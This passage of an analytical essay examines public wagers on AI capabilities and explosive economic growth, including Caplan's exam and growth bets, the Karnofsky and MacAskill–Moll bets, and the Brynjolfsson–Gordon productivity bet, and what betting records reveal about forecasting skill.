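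In the same post, Caplan said he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, which corresponds to an 88–91% chance of an A on each exam. GPT-4's A had therefore raised his estimate of Barnett's chances from about 11% to 85–90%. Under Bayes' rule, which is used to calculate how far evidence should shift a probability, he must have thought the result at least 45 times as likely if Barnett was going to win as if he wasn't. That is easily enough to overcome odds of 19 to 1, and Caplan admitted that base rates had failed him.

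Both figures are rough. Caplan stated his earlier expectation only after it had turned out wrong, and being unsurprised by an even mix isn't quite the same as predicting one. The exams also aren't independent, because the same AI takes all six and the same professor grades them. If the AI in 2029 were equally likely to get all A's or all B's, the chance of an A on each exam would still be 50%, but Barnett's chance of winning would also be 50%. Caplan's talk of a mix suggests he had something closer to the 11% in mind.

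### Where the bet stands

Caplan did not concede in March 2023, partly because he still had a small chance of winning and partly because high inflation kept reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. In an April interview, The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), he said he would probably lose and was hoping to get lucky. That summer, while arranging a second bet with Barnett about economic growth, Caplan again said Barnett would probably win the first.

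Conceding early would be a courtesy to Barnett, because Caplan otherwise holds Barnett's $500 until the test. If Caplan earned 5% a year on it, he would have made about $170 by January 2029. At 3% inflation, the $1,000 he would then pay Barnett would be worth about $840 in 2023 money. Julian Simon conceded his timber bet years early, but he wasn't holding his opponent's stake.

There is no public sign that Caplan has conceded or paid since. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), a set of forecasting questions about his wagers that opened that March, still described him as unbeaten. Metaculus' *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020) at one point had a median forecast of January 2025 from 34 forecasters.

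The exam bet is formally open until January 30, 2029, but Caplan could settle it sooner by giving the six exams to an AI.

Traders on Manifold also expected Caplan to lose. A copy of the site's page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, apparently from early 2025, lists a related market that gave him a 7% chance of winning. Even that price may be too high, for the same reason that extinction prices on Manifold can stay too high.

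AI has improved a lot since GPT-4. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, October 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the final answer right on 98% of them, for less than $3 each. It's hard to imagine such a model getting a B on two of Caplan's midterms, unless the grading is unusual. Caplan has effectively lost the bet, though not formally.

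### Does an A show anything useful?

Several of Caplan's readers thought the bet was about the wrong thing. One wrote that passing exams isn't economically useful, except perhaps to students who want to cheat, and would rather have bet on AI writing advertisements or television scripts. Another joked that studies show very little overlap between what AIs do in school and the skills they need on the job. The joke was about Caplan's book *The Case Against Education*, where he argues that employers value degrees mainly as a sign of ability and only a little for what students learn.

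Caplan's theory gives a good reason to interpret an AI's grades cautiously. An employer who sees an A can guess that the student is clever, and also that she turns up, finishes what she starts and follows instructions, because students without these habits rarely get A's. An AI can get an A without these habits, so its grade is a weaker sign of how useful it would be at work.

In Caplan's defense, he had set the exam to answer a narrower question. Tabarrok had claimed that AI was better at economics than most of their students, and the students' own exam was an obvious test of that. GPT-4 improved on the exam and many other tasks at once, so nobody had to build an AI specially for exams, which the reader who preferred television scripts had doubted anyone would do.

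By 2026 there was better evidence about whether AI could do actual jobs. Jason Furman (2026) argues in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with about 35 when he chaired it under President Obama. Many of his friends and former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of the claim. Furman knows the work well, but his estimate is a judgment that nobody has tested. He also distinguishes reproducing what the council did from deciding what it should do next.

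Research is a harder test, and AI does much worse at it. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an article in The Economist about Yanagizawa-Drott and Willner, who used an AI verifier to check 1,000 economics papers written by AI. All had errors, and 842 had at least one severe error, some of them bad enough to invalidate the main result. A separate check of 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals found a grave error in about one in ten. The true gap between AI and human papers may be smaller, because the two checks used different methods and papers accepted by the best journals are not typical of human work.

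Another study that Cowen quotes found that AI papers fall short of published ones mostly in their ideas and much less in their execution. A midterm tests execution almost exclusively, because the professor has already chosen a question they know has an answer. So the readers were right that an A leaves out much of what an economist is paid for, though Furman's account suggests that it covers a good deal of a junior economist's job.

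Caplan told The Guardian that GPT-4's progress meant AI's economic effects would be bigger and come sooner than he had thought. He added that he had expected very little, so the effects could be ten times larger than that and still not be huge. The first telephones dated from the 1870s, he said, but it took about 80 years before people could make reliable calls to Europe.

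## Bets on explosive growth or collapse

Caplan expects AI to take decades to change the economy, as electricity and the internet did. Several people have bet that it will happen much faster. Economic output is easier to bet on than extinction, because statisticians already measure it and in most possible futures both sides will be alive and able to pay. A bet on output also suits people who expect AI to cause drastic change but don't know whether it will be good or bad.

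### Four times as much, or half

Holden Karnofsky has a bet with Caplan that pays Karnofsky $5,000 if inflation-adjusted world output in any year up to the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with consumer prices. Once the result is clear, the loser has three months to pay and concede publicly.

For world output to quadruple in 20 years, it has to grow by about 7.2% a year (4^(1/20) − 1). The historical average is 3.5%, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, and at that rate output only doubles in 20 years. A boom that started later would have to be faster. If growth stayed at 3.5% until 2035, it would have to average about 12% a year after that, or 23% if it stayed there until 2040.

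Economists who study explosive growth often define it as 30% a year. If growth jumped from 3.5% to 30% in 2041, output would be almost five times its 2024 level by 2044, and Karnofsky would win easily. If the jump came a year later, output would reach only 3.94 times its 2024 level, just short of the four times he needs to win.

Odds of 5:1 imply a probability of one in six, so Karnofsky should think his chance of winning is better than that. He believes his side would have lost in every previous 20-year period in human history. But the terms don't require AI to cause the outcome. A nuclear war that halved world output would also win him the bet, so his probability of an AI boom or an AI catastrophe could be lower than one in six.

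Caplan judges his own bet. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it "plausible" that output reached either level, a lower standard than proof. Caplan also has a strong reason to be fair, because the damage to his reputation from cheating a well-known opponent would far outweigh the $6,000.

They need a judge because the bet is about real output, even if official statistics miss it. Caplan has promised to count "weird" production that statisticians might leave out, such as things that AIs build in outer space and no human buys or sells. Karnofsky was thinking of AI systems outside human control that produce enormous amounts without enriching or attacking people. Statisticians normally value goods at the prices people pay, so Caplan would have to guess what this production was worth. This promise protects Karnofsky from losing because the statistics missed real output, but it also brings back some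 of the vagueness that a bet on output was supposed to remove.

If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the end, nobody owes any money, but the bet still has an official winner. Caplan has named Alex Tabarrok, Maxwell Tabarrok and Zixuan Ma, in that order, as backup judges. The rule makes Karnofsky less likely to collect the $5,000 if he wins through collapse than through explosive growth, because a catastrophe that halved world output would probably kill many people, possibly including him or Caplan.

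### Fifteen percent in a year

The bet between Benjamin Moll and William MacAskill is about the speed of economic growth. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, it consists of three separate bets at 4:1 odds. Moll has staked $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000. Andrew Ho has staked $100,000 against $25,000 from Samuel Albanie and another $100,000 against $25,000 from Tom Cohen. The stakes total $240,000 against $60,000, all adjusted for inflation.

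MacAskill's side needs US real output per person to rise 15% above its earlier peak within a year, by the end of 2033. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 88 in a recession and is back up to 102 a year later. It has grown 16% in a year but is only 2% above its earlier peak, so the recovery doesn't count.

The threshold is so high that output per person could grow by 10% every year from 2027 to 2033, nearly doubling, and Moll's side would still win. The implied probability of 20%, spread evenly over the bet's roughly seven years, is about 3% a year.

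Real output is hard to raise that fast because statisticians weight each industry by how much people spend on it. If AI doubled the output of industries that account for 15% of spending, and nothing else changed, total output would rise by about 15%. In practice it would rise by less, because prices in the booming industries would fall and their weight would shrink. AI could therefore transform software and advertising within a year without bringing growth near the threshold, if builders, nurses and hairdressers worked no faster than before.

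A change in how the government counts population could also hurt MacAskill's side of the bet. If the count included AI systems, measured output per person could collapse even during an enormous boom. With 350 million humans and a billion AIs, it would be about a quarter of output per human. MacAskill proposed a clause under which only human beings count.

Unlike Karnofsky's bet, this one relies on official figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. If the threshold for MacAskill's side is met early, the bet ends at once, and later data revisions don't reopen it. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the two sides wait for the bureau's third estimate for that quarter. A neutral arbiter would settle any dispute, but the two sides haven't chosen one yet.

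The terms require no escrow and call the bet "an honor commitment backed by reputation". Ho would owe $200,000 only after the US economy had grown faster than ever before in peacetime, and he would probably find it easier to pay then.

If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity that MacAskill chooses. The charity must work on AI safety, AI governance or reducing existential risk. Suggestions include METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the AI safety group Redwood Research. The other four would receive cash.

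So far, forecasts favor Moll. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that labor economist Gad Levanon expects US output to grow by 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession. That would be strong growth, but about a quarter of what MacAskill's side needs.

### Thirty percent in a year

Caplan's growth bet with Matthew Barnett is more extreme and gives Barnett more time. Barnett wins if, before January 1, 2043, world output in any single year is more than 30% above its previous peak. If he wins, Caplan pays him whatever $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 index of American shares on July 27, 2023 is then worth. If he loses, he pays Caplan the value of $500 invested on the same day. The implied probability is again 20%. If either man dies before the bet is settled, it is void and neither is declared the winner.

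Barnett had already made a similar bet with Ted Sanders, for $4,000 against $1,000 of a fund that tracks the same index. He also wins that bet if the world's energy consumption rises by 30% in a year. This condition guards against the statistical problem in Moll's bet, because factories full of machines would use a lot of energy even if nobody knew how to value what they made.

Barnett argues that AI workers could multiply much faster than human ones. It takes about 20 years to raise a worker, but a company can copy software almost for free and is limited mainly by how quickly it can make chips. The AI workers could then help improve the next generation of AI. Barnett expects this to speed up growth enormously until it reaches physical limits.

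Caplan thinks limits on resources, distribution, technology and above all politics will get in the way long before that. He asks how world output could more than double in a year when it takes a decade to get building permits. The bet only requires a 30% rise, so he makes Barnett's task sound harder than it is, but his argument still applies because a 30% rise in a year would also require a huge amount of building. He doubts that a very persuasive AI could talk regulators out of their rules, because he thinks there is a limit to how persuasive anybody can be.

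World economic growth has stayed far below 30% since 2023, though the bet has 16 years left. The table shows how the three bets would be settled in a few possible futures.

| Possible future | Karnofsky | MacAskill's side | Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stays close to its historical average | loses | loses | loses |
| World output and US output per person grow 12% a year from 2030 | wins | loses | loses |
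| US output per person jumps 16% in 2032, then grows normally | loses | wins | loses |
| World output grows 35% a year from 2036 | wins | loses | wins |

Caplan could win his bet with Barnett, and Moll his bet with MacAskill, even if the economy grew by 12% every year. Most people would say that such growth had proved the believers in AI right. Anyone betting on "explosive growth" has to decide whether "explosive" refers to how fast the economy grows, how long the growth lasts or how soon it starts.

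### A bet that may be nearly over

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University and Robert Gordon of Northwestern University bet on a much more modest change. Brynjolfsson predicted that US productivity, the amount that private businesses outside farming produce per hour of work, would grow by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* gives the 2010s average as 1.1%, so he was predicting that the growth rate would rise by more than 60%.

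The bet is on the website Long Bets, with stakes of $400. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that it was "more of a reputational bet". He expects productivity to follow a J-curve, in which companies spend years reorganizing around a new technology with little gain before output per hour rises sharply. Gordon answered that smartphones and apps had brought only modest gains over 20 years and were minor compared with replacing horses with trucks.

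Brynjolfsson is ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that productivity grew by 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to the second quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual growth rate of 3.6% for the third quarter. One quarter can be misleading, and the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% over the year to that quarter.

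Based on these figures, Gordon would win only if productivity growth fell to about 1% a year for the rest of the decade. That could happen, since growth was roughly that slow in the 2010s, but Gordon has said he is "clearly going to lose", according to Kelly Services' *Technology & innovation*, which summarizes a Bloomberg article. He now thinks AI will transform or eliminate about a third of American white-collar jobs within five years.

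Gordon may be conceding more than he needs to. Brynjolfsson is winning the bet with a growth rate equal to the average since 1947, so he needs only a return to normal after an unusually bad decade. It is also unclear how much AI has contributed. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), written at the Federal Reserve, finds that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far, and that the recent improvement probably comes from causes that predate generative AI. Daniel Rock, who developed the J-curve idea with Brynjolfsson, thinks today's statistics partly reflect the machine learning of the 2010s, and that programs like ChatGPT are too new to have affected them.

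The terms don't mention AI, so Brynjolfsson collects whether or not AI caused the change. A bet on a broad statistic is easy to settle partly because nobody has to agree on why the number moved.

The productivity figure can also change later. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), but the official figure is now 2.1%. The difference won't matter much if he wins comfortably, but a drop of the same size in the growth rate so far would put Gordon well ahead.

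### A normal economy until 2029

In February 2026, Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" three years later. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes the offer. DeBoer would win only if 17 conditions all held on February 14, 2029. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, real output must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, and no occupational category in the official statistics may have lost half of its jobs.

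Many people told deBoer that the 18% limit on unemployment was so high that he couldn't lose on it. He replied, in a comment on Kling's post about the bet, that unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. He had found it hard to choose limits that AI might break but an ordinary disaster wouldn't. The limit on output is also generous, allowing growth of 10.5% a year for three years.

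But 17 conditions can make a bet risky even if each one is generous. If each had a 97% chance of holding, independently of the others, all 17 would hold only 60% of the time. Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, and 182 traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put it at 61%. The conditions are not independent, because a severe recession would break several at once. The condition about occupations is probably the most likely to fail. Kling pointed out that deBoer would lose if a tiny category shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000, even if the economy as a whole had barely changed.

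Kling's 60% also depends on the short deadline. He thinks many or all of deBoer's limits will be broken within six or eight years, so he would probably take the other side of a longer bet. Alexander balked at the offer, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), and it seems to have gone no further.

### What the winnings would be worth

Most of these bets have a much milder form of a weakness found in bets on doom, where a pessimist who is right about extinction can't spend her winnings. Someone who is right about explosive growth may be so rich by the time he is paid that the winnings matter little to him.

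Let *w* be the value to him of an extra dollar if there is a boom, compared with the value of an extra dollar if there isn't. Earlier calculations assumed that *w* was 1. On MacAskill's side of the 4:1 bet, each dollar staked wins four dollars, worth 4*w* to the winner, with probability *p*, and loses one dollar with probability 1 − *p*. The bet breaks even when

4*pw* = 1 − *p*, or *p* = 1/(1 + 4*w*).

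| Value of a dollar in a boom (*w*) | Break-even probability of a boom |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 1/2 | 33% |
| 1/4 | 50% |
| 1/10 | 71% |

Suppose somebody owns a lot of shares in AI companies and expects to be four times richer if the boom comes. If his satisfaction rises with the logarithm of his spending, as Alice's did in the earlier example, an extra dollar will be worth a quarter as much to him in a boom. He should bet on the boom at 4:1 only if he thinks it is at least 50% likely. Someone who saw him refuse might conclude that he put the chance below 20%, when he could believe it was 45%.

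The same applies to the other side. A sceptic who expected to be four times richer in a boom wouldn't much mind paying out $40,000, so he could reasonably take Moll's side even if he thought a boom 45% likely. If both bettors expected to be that much richer, the odds would imply a 20% chance of a boom, but the bet would show only that one bettor thought a boom more than 50% likely and the other less. Moll's view is clear because he has written that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely, which is better evidence of what he thinks than his willingness to risk $40,000.

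People who depend on their wages might instead be poorer in a boom than without one, if AI did most of the work and the profits went to its owners. Workers' share of US business output was already 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. For somebody who expected to lose his job, *w* might be 2, and betting on the boom would work like unemployment insurance. He could sensibly take MacAskill's side even if he put the chance of a boom as low as 11%.

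MacAskill's personal wealth matters less, because his winnings would go to charity. Their value to him depends on how much good $40,000 would do for AI safety after a year of 15% growth. It might do very little if newly rich donors were already giving the field more than it could use, or if the most dangerous period had passed. It might do more than it would today if powerful AI had made the work more urgent. His stake is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what he expects a boom to look like.

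Caplan and Barnett tried to solve the problem by betting in shares because, as Caplan explained, $2,000 would be a trivial sum by 2043 if Barnett was right. The S&P 500 has risen by about 60% since they made the bet, so Barnett now stands to win about $3,200. If a boom made both the index and Barnett's wealth ten times larger, his winnings would be the same share of his wealth as before, and the break-even probability would stay at 20%. If his wealth grew tenfold but the index only fivefold, because companies outside it made most of the money, his winnings would be worth half as much to him and the break-even probability would be 33%.

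Shares wouldn't help Karnofsky as much, because he also wins if the economy collapses. A poorer person normally values an extra dollar more, so a mild disaster could make his $5,000 more useful. But a collapse counts only if world output halves, and by then the shops might have little to sell and Caplan might be unable to pay. Suppose Karnofsky expects to be four times richer in a boom, puts the chance of a collapse at 5% and expects money to be useless after one. To break even, he would need to put the chance of a boom at 42%. That would make his total chance of winning 47%, almost three times the one in six that the odds imply.

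## What the bets show about forecasting skill

Caplan has won every public bet of his that has come due. He had 9 wins in April 2016, 14 in June 2017 and 20 in January 2020, and he told The Guardian in April 2023 that he had 23. In a 2017 Econlib post, he accepted that one win could easily be luck, but compared a long record to a tennis ranking, which players earn only by beating all comers. He concluded that somebody with his record almost certainly had superior knowledge and judgment. Yudkowsky, who had bet against him on doom five months earlier, agreed and warned other readers not to be "too smart to see the bloody obvious".

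### What 23 wins in a row can show

How impressive Caplan's record is depends on how hard the bets were. Caplan (2016) listed the terms of 22 of them. Of the nine he had won by then, six were at even odds. In another, he staked $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next US president, which made sense only if he was more than 99.5% sure. Against Cowen, he staked $1 to win $10 if US unemployment fell below 5% within 20 years, which made sense if he thought the chance was above about 9%. Each of these counts as one win, as does a bet on the repayment of the 2008 bank bailout, although one reader asked whether anybody had ever taken the other side of that bet.

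Many of the even-odds bets were on things staying much as they were. Caplan bet that France, Germany and Italy would still use the euro at the end of 2010, and that US consumer prices would not jump by 10% in a year. *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan* (Henderson, 2022) describes a bet that was especially safe for Caplan. David Henderson, another economist, bet him $100 that the share of young Americans enrolled at four-year colleges would fall by more than a tenth between 2009 and 2019. Caplan would still have won if the share had dropped from 29.6% to 26.7%, but it rose to 30.4%.

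If a bettor has the same chance *w* of winning every bet, and the bets are independent, the chance of winning all 23 is *w*²³.

| Chance of winning each bet | Chance of winning all 23 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 8 million |
| 80% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 95% | 31% |
| 99% | 79% |

Caplan's streak would be extremely unlikely if his bets were coin tosses, but if he had a 95% chance of winning each one, he would have nearly a one-in-three chance of winning them all. When the record was 20–0, Scott Sumner guessed on Econlib that he would have won about 16 of the same bets himself. At that rate, the chance of winning all 20 is about 1%. Sumner thought some of the bets were hard, such as Caplan's 2008 bet that gasoline would cost no more than $3 a gallon, adjusted for inflation, ten years later. The record is therefore decent evidence that Caplan can recognise a safe bet.

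Caplan's 23 wins are weak evidence of calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things he calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Caplan rarely stated a probability for his bets, and accepting even odds shows only that he thought his chance of winning was above 50%. Winning 23 bets is a normal result if he thought he had a 95% chance on each, but if he thought he had a 70% chance, he was far too cautious.

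Statistical Modeling's *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* credits Caplan with good judgment about which bets to take. Outsiders don't know how many he passed up. He also chooses his opponents, often pundits who have just written something extravagant, and when the stake is $20 or $100 it's easy to find someone who will take a bad bet to make a point. One reader told him that a record of 50–10 would be better than 20–0, since at equal stakes it would earn twice as much. That is good advice for someone betting to make money, but Caplan is mostly trying to embarrass people who exaggerate.

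He told The Guardian that he is almost always "betting against drama". This rule works well for things that usually stay the same, and less well for things that normally change steadily. The two bets he expects to lose are both on things that change steadily. One is the exam bet with Barnett, and the other is a bet that the average global temperature from 2015 to 2029 will be no more than 0.05°C above the average from 2000 to 2014.

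### A bet won by a month

One of the 23 wins was very close. In 2008, Caplan challenged the writer Mark Steyn, who had been predicting the collapse of the European Union and thought 2020 was a cautious date for it. Steyn would win $100 if any member country with more than 10 million people "officially withdraws" before January 1, 2020, even if the EU didn't collapse. Otherwise, Caplan would win $100.

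Britain voted to leave in June 2016, and Steyn declared victory. Caplan (2016) now expected to lose but wouldn't pay until Britain had left. Britain's politicians argued for three and a half years, and the country left on January 31, 2020, a month too late for Steyn to win. In Econlib's *I Win My EU Bet* (2020), Caplan admitted that he "clearly got lucky". Steyn conceded without complaint.

Caplan won his bet about the collapse of the EU, but he would have lost if Britain had left five weeks sooner, even though the other 27 members carried on. He had made the bet possible by replacing Steyn's claim with one that was much easier to define and much more likely to come true. A loss would therefore have been poor evidence that Steyn was right. Caplan says he didn't foresee Brexit, and his win is poor evidence that he did.

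The narrow escape may also have affected Caplan's later bets. He wrote that he had spent far too much time over the previous two years worrying about his perfect record, and that he would remember this before betting again. Someone who wants to protect a perfect record has a reason to accept only very safe bets, so each further win is weaker evidence of skill.

Another of his wins is still in dispute. Caplan had bet that riots and terrorism would kill fewer than 500 people in France between May 2008 and May 2018. Bet On It's *I Win My French Terrorism Bet* reports that his opponent, a professor named Franck, also counted the victims of the Germanwings crash in the Alps and almost everyone killed by the French police. Caplan is surely right that few people would call the crash terrorism, but he regretted not naming a data source and an arbiter in advance.

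### The AI bets that have come due

Caplan's bets on the euro and the price of gasoline are weak evidence of his judgment about AI. Fewer bets on AI itself have been settled, and most of those were between someone who expected fast progress and someone who expected slower progress.

Although Yudkowsky feared AI more than almost anyone, he underestimated it in 2016, when he bet against AlphaGo and lost.

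In April 2022, Matthew Barnett, who later bet against Caplan, and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu challenged a post that put the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years above 30%. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet at even odds that AI would reach no more than one of a list of milestones by the start of 2026. The list included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a high score on a test of competitive programming, a robot that could wash the dishes and put them away, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

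Two people accepted the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023, in the week OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December, two years before the deadline. In a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett wrote that his AI timelines had been too long and that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. If he had extended the existing trends, he would have seen that he was likely to lose.

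In June 2022, Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that within three years an AI would follow complicated instructions for pictures, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Vitor thought this would require real understanding, which pattern-matching programs lacked. The AI would get ten tries at each of five descriptions, and Alexander needed a fully correct picture for three of them, which he got only at the end of the three years.

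Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that Alexander announced after three months that he had won. His readers objected, and professional image labelers gave the AI one out of five. In January 2024 they gave newer programs two out of five, because the llama still had no bell on its tail. On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT got all five right on the first attempt, and the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, confirmed the win.

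Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, staked only their reputations. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any olympiad through 2025.

Christiano proposed a way to keep score. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, a doubling of the odds in his favor, because he had thought that result twice as likely as Christiano had. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that result 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%, a ratio of about 1.1. Some readers thought a doubling was too large a shift for a question that neither man had studied for long, and Christiano mostly agreed.

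In Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano set strict terms before the 2025 contest. The AI had to meet the human time limit of four and a half hours a day, its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, and an incomplete proof would earn no points. AIs from OpenAI and Google both reached the gold-medal standard that July, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

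The result depended partly on that year's problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that an olympiad usually has two hard problems, while the 2025 contest had only one. The AIs solved the other five and failed on the hard one, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen. AI has since gone far beyond olympiad problems, so Epoch's doubts about the medal now serve mainly as a warning against reading too much into one contest.

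Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch bet on the AI business instead. Ellen, who wants to resist the AI companies, will get $25,000 if the market crashes by the end of 2026, and otherwise he pays $5,000. A crash means that at least two of these things happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for either year is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

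The odds imply a probability of one in six. Ellen and Abramovitch also published their own estimates, about 25% and 4% respectively, which bettors seldom do. All three companies now earn far more than the amounts set in the bet, so with less than a month left Abramovitch has all but won. Losing will be only weak evidence against Ellen's main prediction, because he expected a crash by 2029, most plausibly among investors, and thought that subscription revenue might hold up.

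### Did the slower side always lose?

The table includes three bets that are still formally open.

| Subject | Slower or more skeptical side | Other side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | Yudkowsky | his opponents | skeptic lost |
| AI milestones by 2026 | Barnett and Besiroglu | two people who accepted | skeptics conceded early |
| Pictures from instructions by June 2025 | Vitor | Alexander | skeptic lost |
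| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | skeptic lost |
| Caplan's exams by 2029 | Caplan | Barnett | skeptic expects to lose |
| Mathematics papers by 2030 | Litt | Besiroglu | skeptic expects to lose |
| AI market crash by the end of 2026 | Ellen | Abramovitch | skeptic almost certain to lose |

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave Besiroglu 3:1 odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best of 2025. The standard is the number theory in *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, according to Besiroglu's *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (2025). The AI must work without detailed guidance on at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt is the judge. Less than a year later, in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he said he expected to lose.

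Barnett, Besiroglu and Yudkowsky each lost when they bet on slower AI progress and won or pulled ahead when they bet on faster progress. The bets are therefore better evidence about AI than about anyone's forecasting skill.

If the four finished bets had been independent coin tosses, the side expecting faster AI progress would have won all four one time in 16. But they weren't independent, because the last three all depended on the same surge in AI. More bets don't always add much evidence. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager with Michael Vassar on the same medal as Yudkowsky's bet, so that wager adds almost nothing to what Yudkowsky's win showed.

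Early results also favor people who bet on fast progress, because someone who bets that AI will reach a milestone can win on any day before the deadline, while someone who bets against it has to wait until the end. Suppose ten pairs bet in 2022 on ten milestones due by 2030, and AI will reach exactly five of them in time, three of those by 2026. In December 2026 the faster side would lead three to nil, although the final score will be five all. This bias affects the bets by Barnett and Besiroglu, Caplan and Litt. It doesn't affect AlphaGo's match or Alexander's pictures, which had fixed dates, and the olympiad bet ran to its last eligible contest.

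People also choose which results to publicize. Alexander wrote a post about his win and admitted that this was probably bad form. Barnett wrote about his loss, as Henderson did after losing a bet on college enrollment, but others must have paid up quietly. Some results never become clear. Nintil's *A list of all my bets* includes a $100 bet that no program would beat professional players of the video game StarCraft in 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two of them, but the list gives the result as unclear because the program may have won by issuing commands faster than a person could.

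Believers in fast progress have been wrong too, particularly about short periods. Alexander declared victory nearly three years too early. Prediction-market traders gave a 62% chance that judges would award him the bet by the end of 2023, but the judges did not. By 2025, AI had met the milestones that Barnett and Besiroglu listed for mathematics and written tests, but not those for the dishwashing robot and the self-driving car. A skeptic who had bet only against progress by machines in the physical world would have a much better record.

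### Re-running the Simon–Ehrlich bet

The choice of period and measure mattered just as much in the 1980 wager between Simon and Ehrlich that inspired these bets. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) reran the wager over 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007. For each period, they compared the inflation-adjusted cost of a basket that started with equal dollar amounts of the same five metals. Ehrlich would have won 61% of the time, but the decade of the actual bet was one of the 15 worst periods for him.

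Pooley and Tupy replied in *Luck or Insight* (2020). They measured prices by how long a blue-collar American had to work to buy the metals, which makes the metals look cheaper because wages have risen much faster than prices. Simon would have won 54% of the 110 periods up to 2019. The original contract was void if the United States was at war when it ended, and excluding the war years raises Simon's share to 70%.

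These percentages are less precise than they look. The periods from 1980 to 1990 and from 1981 to 1991 share nine of their ten years, so a century of prices contains only about ten separate tests. Even a fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten tosses about 38% of the time.

Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) looked at each metal separately and found that the two men would have split the wins about evenly. Hannah Ritchie, who wrote it, thinks the bet was a poor test, because both men's theories were about the long run and ten years of metal prices mostly reflect booms, slumps and politics. She still sides with Simon, because the world now mines about 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel as in 1900, yet the prices have barely changed.

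Simon's win over Ehrlich should have settled little about whose theory was right. Suppose Simon would win 70% of such bets if his theory were right and 40% if Ehrlich's were. His win is then 1.75 times as likely under his own theory, so a reader who began 50% confident in Simon's theory should end up about 64% confident in it.

The choice of measure can also determine who wins. In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets, on matters such as cropland per person and deaths from AIDS. Simon refused them all, comparing the offer to betting on the condition of a running track when he wanted to bet on the athletes. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* describes a study by Desroches, Geloso and Szurmak, which found that by 2004 Ehrlich's side would have won 11 of the bets and Simon one, with three unclear. But on the measures Simon said he preferred, including life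 expectancy and food per person, he would have won nearly everything except skin cancer.

Caplan answers that a bet carries weight because both sides agreed beforehand that the measure counts. This stops the loser from switching to a different measure afterwards, but it doesn't make the agreed measure a good one. Steyn and Ellen, for example, accepted terms that fitted their own predictions badly.

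### What forecasters expected from AI in 2022

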